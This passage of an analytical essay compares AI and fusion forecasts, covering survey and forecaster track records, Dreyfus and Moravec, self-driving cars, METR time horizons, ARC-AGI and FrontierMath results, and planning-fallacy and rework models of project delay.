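| Most forecasters: length of task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
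| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters: combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: annual revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and Todd says a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. He considers this a small error, which it is over six months, but a ten-year prediction that took three times as long to come true would be twenty years late.

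The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about its own panel, writing in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's date of 2050 could still be right, because its definition of AGI covers all occupations, and an AI can do far better than expected at mathematics while still lagging behind professionals in some other occupation.

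Todd blames much of his error on uncertainty about the trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. The faster pace continued, which made those forecasts too cautious. The same compromise just before a slowdown would have been too optimistic, so 18 months of results can't establish that experts are always too cautious. The forecasts also aren't independent, because nearly all of them depend on the progress of the same few companies.

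Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. The scenario put human-level AI about 27 months after its publication. At 70 to 90 per cent of that pace, it would take about 30 to 39 months, so AI would pass the human level between late 2027 and mid-2028. Readers who kept expecting progress to return to the scenario's full pace would have moved the date later by 0.1 to 0.3 years per year, much more slowly than fusion dates have slipped.

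The largest known error is a forecast about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that an AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to confirm the proof and may take years to do so. He had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

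Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. Alexander thinks there could be a long wait between AI being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs and actually doing half of them. He gives only a 50 per cent chance that the wait is less than ten years, so even if AI gains that ability in 2034, as he predicts, it might not be doing half of knowledge jobs until the 2040s.

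## How AI successes exposed missing abilities, and how fast these were supplied

AI researchers have faced a chain of problems like the one that delayed fusion. When a program masters a task that people took as a sign of intelligence, its failures at other tasks reveal an ability that nobody had built. In the field's first decades, such gaps took a generation or more to close. Since 2019 researchers have designed tests to expose them, and AI systems have mastered each new version sooner than the one before.

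### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in 1965, thought researchers could not tell from their early successes how much work remained. He called the mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his definition of the fallacy as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" with AI at its end, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

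A monkey that climbs a tree gets a few metres closer to the moon, but the rest of the journey requires a different method. If early AI programs were like the monkey, forecasters who extrapolated from the programs' results would keep predicting dates that were too early. But some first steps do lead to the goal. The engineers who launched small liquid-fuelled rockets in the 1920s were making progress towards the moon. Early progress can look similar in both cases, so we need a separate reason to think that a method has a ceiling.

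In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) explains why he doubted that the AI of his day, which stored knowledge as facts and rules, could acquire everyday understanding. A beginner at chess follows rules, such as controlling the centre of the board, but a grandmaster sees the right move almost at once. Dreyfus saw no reason to believe that the grandmaster still follows the beginner's rules unconsciously. He thought that everyday understanding is mostly know-how of this kind, in which case programmers who tried to write it all down as facts would never finish.

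Dreyfus did not claim to have proved AI impossible, and he welcomed neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. Today's leading systems are neural networks, so their success does not refute his argument about rules, and that argument gives no reason to expect them to stall.

Dreyfus's opponents thought he underestimated machines. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was right about what was possible, but it took another 56 years. In 2024, a Google DeepMind arm won 13 of its 29 matches against people.

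John McCarthy, by contrast, wrote in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986) that giving programs common sense had seemed difficult when he proposed it in 1958, and that he had therefore always thought AI would probably be a hard problem. He was recalling this 28 years later, and Mitchell quotes him as saying in 2006 that "AI was harder than we thought". Common sense seems to have been an obstacle that researchers recognised early but underestimated, like several in fusion.

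### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving. *On logic and generative AI* (2024) quotes his explanation. Animals have competed for about a billion years to turn incomplete perceptions into the right action quickly, so people have evolved to do this so well that they do not notice the effort. He argued that abstract thought, which may be less than 100,000 years old, feels hard because people are still bad at it, not because it is hard in itself.

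Anyone who judges a task by how hard it feels will mispredict which tasks computers will master first. In 1966 Seymour Papert set a group of students at MIT to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer, but computers did not recognise everyday objects reliably until the 2010s.

Moravec's argument explains the first fifty years of AI better than the last fifteen. Computers learned to recognise speech and photographs before they could do research mathematics, although hearing and sight are far older than algebra. The supply of examples may matter more than the age of the skill, since the internet has plenty of text and labelled pictures but few recordings of how it feels to tie a shoelace. But part of the paradox remains. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but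 still struggled to count the objects in an image or reason about physical space.

Mitchell combines both arguments in a list of four fallacies. The first two are assuming that narrow skills lie on a continuum with general intelligence, and that what is easy for people is easy for machines. The third is being misled by names, such as calling a test "reading comprehension" when a program can pass it by exploiting statistical patterns. The fourth is assuming that intelligence is only in the brain and needs no body. In 2021 she thought the field's cycle of booms and slumps would probably continue, but no slump has come since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

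### From theorem provers to AI agents

In 1956 a program called Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a landmark of formal logic. By about 1970 another program, SHRDLU, could follow English commands to move simulated blocks. According to Dreyfus, researchers ran into trouble when they moved on to children's stories. A four-year-old who hears that a girl shook her piggy bank and it made no sound knows that the girl has no money. The programs could not infer this because nobody had given them the everyday knowledge it requires.

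Marvin Minsky had hoped that ten million facts might be enough to give machines common sense. Douglas Lenat began testing the idea in 1984 with Cyc, a project to write such facts down. Cyc eventually held more than 20 million statements, but it did not give machines common sense.

The expert systems of the 1980s failed in a related way, working within a speciality but breaking down outside it. Lenat liked to describe a program for diagnosing skin diseases that, when told about a rusty car, diagnosed measles. Mitchell explains that the specialists who supplied the rules relied on background knowledge they were not aware of and so never mentioned.

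In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but it could only play chess. In 2012 a neural network cut the error rate in a leading image-recognition competition from 26 to 15 per cent, and within three years the best networks made fewer errors than a trained person. But researchers found in 2013 that changing a picture too slightly for people to notice could make a network misidentify it. Networks also learned shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass they usually stand on.

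Language models then produced fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it was false. As they improved, companies gave them longer jobs, which exposed another weakness. A model does not learn from its work as a new employee does, because its network stays the same after training. It keeps only notes or whatever fits in its working memory. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, a panel of 24 researchers reported in 2025 that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and had no structured memory of past events. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that one reason AGI might come late is that AI may need continuous learning that improvised notes cannot replace.

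| Success | Missing ability | Gap evident | Gap mostly closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist, SHRDLU | common sense | about 1970 | about 2023 |
| Expert systems | coping outside a speciality | mid-1980s | about 2023 |
| Deep Blue | doing more than one thing | 1997 | about 2020 |
| Image recognition | resisting small, odd changes | 2013 | still open |
| Fluent language models | avoiding false statements | about 2020 | partly closed |
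| AI agents on long jobs | learning on the job | about 2025 | still open |

The closing dates are rough judgements, and a strict critic would say the common sense gap is still open. Even so, the first three gaps appeared over a span of 27 years, and large language models closed them all within about three years of each other, although nobody had designed the models specifically for any of them. If each missing ability needed its own invention, every newly exposed gap would add years to a forecast. But when one method supplies several abilities at once, predicted dates can suddenly move earlier, as they did in the surveys of AI researchers after 2022.

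### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the clearest case of a long delay after an early success. By August 2012 Google's experimental cars had driven about 300,000 miles. The next month its co-founder Sergey Brin said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people would experience the technology, meaning by 2017. Mitchell collects later forecasts for 2020, none of which came true. In 2015 The Guardian predicted in a headline that readers would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. Business Insider expected 10 million self-driving cars by then, and several carmakers were aiming for the same year. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars on the road a year later.

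The cars could already handle ordinary driving, but they still had to cope with an enormous variety of rare situations. Suppose one of these situations arises once in 10 million miles. A test fleet that drives a million miles a year will meet it about once a decade, so its engineers may never find out that the car mishandles it. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and would meet it about 300,000 times in that year.

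Proving that a car is safe takes even longer. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had the same death rate, r, the chance that it would drive m miles without a death would be e^(−rm). For that chance to fall below 5 per cent, m must be at least

ln(20)/r = 3.0/(1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 250 million miles.

Google's total in 2012 was about a thousandth of that.

The serious accidents involved situations the engineers had not planned for. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Investigators found that the software did not allow for pedestrians outside marked crossings. In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then pulled over as it would after a minor collision, dragging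 her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding the service a year later.

Success at a larger scale exposed further problems. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. This worked when single lights failed, but in December 2025 a power cut darkened lights across San Francisco. The requests piled up, and cars blocked streets while they waited for answers.

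Even so, driverless taxis are now in service. Waymo opened its driverless service in the Phoenix area to the public in October 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and planned to open in about 20 more cities. Baidu runs a large driverless service in China. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries in 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. That mileage is only half of what the calculation above requires to compare death rates.

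How late self-driving cars were depends on the milestone. Brin's forecast came true about three years late if one city counts. The forecast of 10 million cars is already more than six years late, since Waymo had only a few thousand cars in early 2026. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, attributes about five years of Waymo's delay to regulation rather than technical problems.

### Time horizons and reliability

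A car must be right almost every time, so METR's measurements of reliability bear on the same problem. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve to each system's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when t equals h, so h is called the 50 per cent time horizon. An AI with a two-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the AI itself takes.

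The horizon has grown from a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though other recent estimates are closer to four months.

Time horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is higher. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Accumulated mistakes can explain only part of this gap. If the AI had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 93 minutes. Because the estimate was only 27 minutes, the AI must have been failing some fairly short tasks for other reasons. This fits the "jagged" performance that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which systems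 do hard things well and fail at easier ones.

AI does become more reliable at tasks of a given length. In METR's January table, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about three and a half hours, meaning that it could complete tasks that take a person that long about half of the time. About eight months later, in April 2026, the best 80 per cent horizon reached three hours, so AI could complete tasks of roughly the same length four times in five. But 80 per cent is still a low standard for many jobs. On the curve for Opus 4.5, the success rate reaches 99 per cent only for tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That figure extrapolates well beyond what the curve can support, but it shows why a long 50 per cent horizon may be of little use to someone who needs a dependable worker.

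METR (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Too few of the tasks are that long. To estimate the task length at which an AI succeeds half of the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the AI fails. The best systems now complete almost all of them, so a few long tasks determine the result. Even for Opus 4.5, the uncertainty range ran from under two hours to more than 20. In March 2026, a correction to METR's method also cut some recent values by up to 20 per cent.

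### Tests built to expose the next gap

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers do not help. Language models grew enormously over the next five years but still scored close to zero. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 76 per cent.

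Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released a second version in March 2025. Its puzzles were harder and often combined several rules, and the team chose ones that a program could not solve by trying huge numbers of possibilities. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, both versions measured "passive" intelligence, because the solver received all the information at the start. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the aim is.

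| Version | Released | Best general AI model at release | First verified score above 60% | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | near 0% | December 2024 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | February 2026 | 11 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.4% or 0.5% | September 2026 | 5 |

The best AI score when ARC-AGI-3 launched was 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize revised this to 0.5 per cent in April. People had solved every game. In July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's new model and noted that, if the recent trend continued, scores would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year. That forecast was, if anything, too slow. The record had reached 30.2 per cent by the time The Decoder published *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and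 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

Part of this steep rise comes from the scoring. The score on each level is the number of actions a good human player needed divided by the number the AI needed, then squared, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. An AI that finishes every level with five times as many actions as the human scores 4 per cent, while one that needs 1.26 times as many scores 63 per cent, so a fourfold improvement in efficiency raises the score about sixteenfold. The launch scores were still real failures, because an AI that scored below 1 per cent can have finished hardly any levels at a reasonable pace.

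The score also depends on how much the AI can remember. The model scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's standard setup, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 per cent in a setup that also preserved its reasoning between steps and condensed long histories. OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got 38.3 per cent from a model that ARC Prize had scored at 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the gain as a tripling, so OpenAI's own baseline must have been higher than ARC Prize's figure. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not software made for the test.

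Mathematicians built FrontierMath Tier 4 to last as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released its 50 research-level problems in July 2025, and the best AI solved about 5 per cent. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch corrected the tier and reduced it to 43 problems. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been due to errors in the test. Fourteen months after the tier's release, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, missing only one of the 43, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

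FrontierMath tests whether AI can answer questions that people have chosen. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) makes much larger claims for AI, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. A computer can verify that each step follows, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. A single trade-press report is also weak evidence for such a result. Even by VentureBeat's account, people still chose what to work on and supplied the first strategies.

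These results are evidence against the idea that human-level AI must always recede, because researchers kept finding new gaps but AI developers closed them faster and faster. They are weaker evidence against a long wait for HLMI, because a company can work to improve its score on a test with a fixed set of puzzles, but "learning on the job" has no fixed puzzles or score.

### The dispute over moving goalposts

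Some AI researchers complain that critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. Critics reply that the success shows the old test never measured intelligence. The history of chess programs supports both views. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might get bored and refuse to play. Hardly anyone believed this after Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The critics had changed their test, but they had a good reason, because Deep Blue could only play chess.

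The first ARC test is another on which a model can score highly without any general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model, trained only on ARC puzzles in about four hours on one chip, that matched o3's 2024 score, though on a public set of puzzles. It scored only 17 per cent on the second version.

The two sides make different predictions about new tests. A model that has acquired an ability should do well on an unfamiliar test of it on the first try, while a model that has only learned the old test should fail. In early 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on the first ARC test and 77 per cent on the second, but under 1 per cent on the third when it was released in March. The third test is scored more harshly and also tests exploration, but a drop that large still favours the critics' view.

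Later evidence is mixed. The Decoder reports on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games that AI companies could not have practised on. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic trained after the ARC games became public, had far outscored its rivals on ARC-AGI-3. On Witness, it only tied with two of them, and it did worse than its own predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. But GPT-6 Astra leads on both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath and also writes software, so critics cannot dismiss it for doing only one thing, as they could Deep Blue, which only played chess.

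A fourth ARC test, or any other new test that most people find easy, would help settle the matter if AI systems attempted it on the day of release. High scores would mean that test designers were running out of gaps to expose, while another result near zero would mean that the systems still depended heavily on practice.

Critics can also commit themselves in advance. In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, bet Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and writing a Pulitzer-quality book. Neither man can now change the list, although they may still disagree about what counts as Pulitzer quality.

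Researchers remain divided over whether something fundamental is missing. In the AI association's 2025 survey of 475 people, 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Playtech reports that in the October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 52.4 per cent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2 per cent said current methods might be enough, and 19.4 per cent said they were enough. The questions and samples differ too much to show that opinion has shifted.

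Some people who believe that AGI needs a breakthrough still think it is close or already here. In the same poll, 66 per cent of respondents said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, by 2031. That share and the 52.4 per cent who thought a breakthrough was needed add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least 18 per cent must have given both answers.

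## Why plans leave out work

Many of the dates for fusion and AI that proved too early were sincere predictions. Planners often ignore how long similar projects took, or forget that a project has to wait for its slowest part. Finished work may contain flaws that nobody has found, and solving one problem may reveal others that the plan didn't include.

### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two ways of estimating how long a project will take. A planner can take the inside view, by thinking through the steps of the particular project, or the outside view, by looking at how long such projects usually last. They argued that people naturally take the inside view and therefore underestimate the time needed, even when they know that their earlier projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky called this error the planning fallacy.

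Part of their explanation is arithmetic. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but there are many of them. If twenty independent disturbances each have a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent.

A planner can rightly judge each possible disturbance unlikely and still be wrong to expect none. Kahneman and Tversky thought that adding a safety margin rarely solves this, because people stay too close to their first estimate.

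In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested the idea on 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses. Each student predicted when their thesis would be ready and gave best-case and worst-case dates.

| Prediction | Average days predicted | Share of students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
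| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students actually took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who still had not finished two semesters later, so the real delay was longer. Even the worst-case dates were too early for about half the students.

In a second experiment, students expected to finish their school assignments in 5.8 days but took 10.7. They were 74 per cent sure of their dates on average, yet met only 37 per cent of them. Students who knew in advance that Buehler and colleagues would check their predictions were as optimistic as the rest, so a wish to impress the researchers doesn't explain the result. In a third experiment, students thought aloud while predicting. Plans for the task made up 71 per cent of their thoughts, and possible future problems only 3 per cent.

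Reminding people of the past does not help much. In a fourth experiment, students had to complete a one-hour computer exercise within a week or two. Those who first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished still expected to take 5.3 days and took 6.3. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to describe how this exercise could end up as late as their usual work. On average, they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Individual predictions were still off by an average of 1.9 days, about the same as for students given no such instructions, but the errors fell on both sides. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, likewise found that people who knew they tended to finish late were no less optimistic in their predictions. A structured comparison with past projects reduced the bias in three of her four experiments.

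The fallacy has limits. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when another student would finish, the observers' dates were too late. *Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed* (Fradera, 2011) reports that people also tend to overestimate how long small tasks take and underestimate large ones. The students were predicting their own work over days or weeks and had plenty of earlier assignments to compare it with, whereas a fusion physicist in 1971 had no finished fusion programme to use as a comparison. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with hardly any comparable cases. The experiments therefore apply more directly to a company predicting its own reactor than to a surveyed researcher predicting the progress of a whole field.

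The thesis experiment also gives a rough idea of how much slippage the planning fallacy could cause. Suppose a planner always underestimates the time left by a factor k. If the project will really end in year T, the date predicted in year t is

D(t) = t + (T − t)/k,

so the slip rate is 1 − 1/k. The students took 55.5/33.9, or 1.64, times as long as they had predicted. If they had repeated that error at every update, their dates would have slipped by 0.39 years per year, which is at the bottom of the range that the fusion remarks collected by Takeda and colleagues support. The slip rate of about 0.9 between Bhabha's forecast and Cowley's would require planners to underestimate the remaining time tenfold. Unless fusion forecasters were far worse judges than students, the planning fallacy can explain only part of that record.

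### Whether longer lists help

If planners forget steps, making them list the steps should lengthen their estimates. The psychologists Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested this in 2004. In one experiment, people estimated how many days their Christmas shopping would take (described in Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*). Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates. Listing the steps also reduced underestimation in Kruger and Evans's other tasks, such as formatting a document.

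Their participants always underestimated to begin with, so the experiments couldn't show whether the lists improved people's judgement or merely raised their estimates. In *Bigger Not Better*, Peetz, Buehler and colleagues tested this by asking Canadian students to predict their spending. For the coming week, students without a list predicted $83 and spent $131, while those who first listed their purchases predicted $170 and spent $173. For a weekend, students without a list were closer, predicting $60 and spending $73, while those with a list predicted $117 and spent only $79. The lists raised the estimates whether or not they had been too low. Even for the week, when the average total was almost right, students bought only about half of the items they had listed.

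The effect also depends on which steps a list includes. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. Students whose instructions mentioned italics and bold type, which are quick to add, gave shorter estimates than those whose instructions mentioned no steps. In another of their experiments, mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

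Breaking a task into parts does not always reduce the planning fallacy. In *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, Huang (2021) had online workers break down a to-do list and found no reduction in the bias, though the project was small and used only one kind of list. A conference poster by Carney (2023) reports that breaking tasks down lengthens estimates only when the uncertainty comes from chance events, not from a lack of knowledge. A dissertation by Xiao (2025) reports that dividing a task into detailed subcategories makes people plan more ambitiously.

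A detailed plan is not necessarily realistic. Adding the tritium blanket to an early fusion schedule would have made it more realistic, but dividing the plasma heating into ten familiar steps probably would not have.

### Waiting for the slowest part

A planner can estimate every part of a project correctly and still give a date that is much too early for the whole. Suppose a machine needs five parts, which different teams build at the same time, and each part has a 50 per cent chance of being ready by the planned date. If the parts are independent, the chance that all five will be ready is

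0.5⁵ = 3 per cent.

If n independent parts each have a chance p of being on time, the chance that they will all be on time is pⁿ. For the five-part machine to have an even chance of being on time, each part would need an 87 per cent chance.

When tasks follow one another, an early finish can make up for a late one. Parallel tasks lack this advantage, because a part that arrives early has to wait for the others.

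The calculation changes if the parts are not independent. A funding cut or a shared supplier's bankruptcy may delay them all, and a good year may help them. The table assumes that each team's error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one year.

| Correlation between the five parts | Chance that all are on time | Average delay to the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1.2 years |
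| 0.5 | 17% | 0.8 years |
| 1 | 50% | none |

If delays to the parts are positively correlated, the whole project is more likely to finish on time than if they were independent, but never more likely than any single part. Competition between the parts makes an on-time finish less likely. If managers rescue one part by taking engineers from another, the five may never all be on time. A late part may also force other teams to redesign theirs, which lowers each team's own chance of finishing on time below 50 per cent.

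High-level machine intelligence is an extreme case of a project with parallel parts, because it arrives only when machines can do every task, including the last one they master. But the tasks are closely linked, since one method can supply several abilities at once, as large language models did.

When only one of several attempts has to succeed, however, each additional attempt raises the overall chance of success. If five independent fusion companies each had a 10 per cent chance of opening a plant by 2035, the chance of at least one plant would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. A sceptic could therefore be right to doubt each company and still be too pessimistic about the industry. The chance would be lower in practice because the companies are not independent, since several need the same tritium supply and heat-resistant materials.

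### Hidden rework

The account so far assumes that a finished task stays finished. In the late 1970s Kenneth Cooper, an American consultant, built a computer model of naval shipbuilding without this assumption. He used system dynamics, which simulates how quantities build up and feed back on one another over time. His model sorts a project's tasks into three groups: those still to do, those done properly, and those done with a flaw nobody has found. Staff report the last two groups as finished. When testing or later work exposes a flaw, the task goes back on the list, and the repair may also be flawed. Cooper called this the rework cycle.

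In a hypothetical project, a team has 100 tasks and completes ten a month, so it plans to finish in ten months. But 30 per cent of its work, including repairs, is flawed, and flaws go unnoticed for three months on average.

| Month | Reported as complete | Actually sound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 35% |
| 10 | 79% | 70% |
| 13 | 100% | 91% |
| 18 | almost 100% | 97% |
| 22 | almost 100% | 99% |

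At month 5 the project seems only slightly behind, and a manager who extrapolates from the reports will expect it to finish about two months late. By month 13 the team has marked every task complete, but nine tasks still contain hidden flaws. The team needs another nine months to find and fix nearly all of them.

Rework accounts for only part of the delay. If a share f of all work is flawed, the total work is 1/(1 − f) times the original list. Here that is 143 tasks, or a little over 14 months at full speed. The rest of the delay comes from waiting for the flaws to appear. If they appeared after one month instead of three, the project would reach 99 per cent in about 15 months, even with just as many mistakes.

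David Ford and John Sterman applied the idea to product development in 2003. They used the name "90 per cent syndrome" for a common pattern in which a project reaches about 90 per cent completion on schedule, then stalls and takes about twice as long as planned. In their model, overlapping the stages of a project makes this worse, because people start building on designs before the flaws in them are found. Managers also hide flaws they know about, hoping that another team will have to admit to a delay first.

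Cooper built his model for a shipyard that was claiming about half a billion dollars from the US Navy, so it is better evidence that rework could explain a long delay than that rework was the main cause in that case. But rework is easy to recognise at ITER, where workers had to remove and repair a section of the machine they had already installed.

Waiting for flaws to appear is especially likely to delay a fusion project, because some flaws appear only when the whole machine runs. If radiation takes years to weaken a wall, engineers can't learn in the first month of testing that they chose a poor steel.

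### Tasks that nobody had listed

Rework adds effort to tasks already on the list. Research can also add new tasks, as when physicists found a better way to confine plasma in 1982 and then had to deal with the bursts it caused. A simple branching model, which uses invented numbers and isn't fitted to fusion or AI, illustrates how such discoveries affect a predicted date.

Suppose all tasks are the same size, and each completed task reveals m new ones on average. Each listed task then leads to m new tasks, which lead to m² more, and so on. The total work for each task on the original list is

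1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

This is 2 tasks if m is 0.5, 5 if m is 0.8 and 20 if m is 0.95. If m is 1, the project would still end eventually by chance, but its expected length is infinite. If m is above 1, the project may never end.

Suppose a team starts with 100 tasks, completes ten a year, and has an m of 0.8. At every update, it assumes its current list includes all the remaining work.

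| Year | Tasks done | Known tasks left | Reported progress | Predicted remaining time | Predicted end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 10 years | year 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 | 56% | 8 years | year 18 |
| 20 | 200 | 60 | 77% | 6 years | year 26 |
| 30 | 300 | 40 | 88% | 4 years | year 34 |
| 40 | 400 | 20 | 95% | 2 years | year 42 |
| 50 | 500 | 0 | 100% | 0 | year 50 |

The team works steadily and honestly, but the project takes five times as long as planned. Reported progress rises quickly at first and then slows, so the last 12 per cent takes 20 years. The predicted date moves eight years later each decade, a slip rate of 0.8, which equals m.

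The slip rate equals m exactly. If the team completes v tasks a year, it also discovers mv new ones, so its list shrinks by (1 − m)v tasks a year. The predicted remaining time therefore falls by 1 − m years per year, which means the predicted finish date slips by m years per year. At m = 1, the team finds a new task for every one it finishes, so its list never gets shorter and the end is always ten years away, as in the joke about fusion. Turchi's complaint that the reactor gets a year further away every year corresponds to m = 2.

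Working faster would not let a field finish if m stayed at 1. If the team doubled its speed, the predicted wait would drop from ten years to five and stay there. The date can keep getting closer only if m falls below 1. At the original speed, the remaining 100 tasks would take 20 years if m fell to 0.5, and ten years if there were no more surprises.

In a real field, m might well fall as engineers move from unknown physics to parts that resemble ones they have already built, but it might also jump when they start something new. For example, a team that had solved all its plasma problems could see its list of unsolved problems grow again once it ran the first tritium blanket.

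So far the team's speed has been constant. If it grows by a fraction g per year, and each forecast assumes that the current speed will last, the slip rate becomes

m − gR,

where R is the predicted remaining time in years. Dates then move earlier whenever gR is greater than m, even if every solution still exposes new problems. This effect is strongest for distant dates. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers put HLMI 24 years away, and a year later their date was five years earlier. In the model, that takes a rise in speed of about 21 per cent in one year if m is 0, or 23 per cent if m is 0.5. The surveyed researchers were not working through a list of tasks, so these figures aren't an estimate of real progress. They do show that a modest change in pace can cause a large change in a distant date.

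One solution can also remove several tasks at once, as language models did, which makes m negative for that step. If a funding cut slows the work, g is negative and the date slips faster than m alone would imply.

### How to estimate m

Forecasters who knew m, the share of the total work missing from their list, could multiply the work on their list by 1/(1 − m), and their dates would no longer slip on average. But when m is high, a small error in m causes a large error in the estimate. A forecaster who put m at 0.90 when it was 0.95 would expect half the true amount of work.

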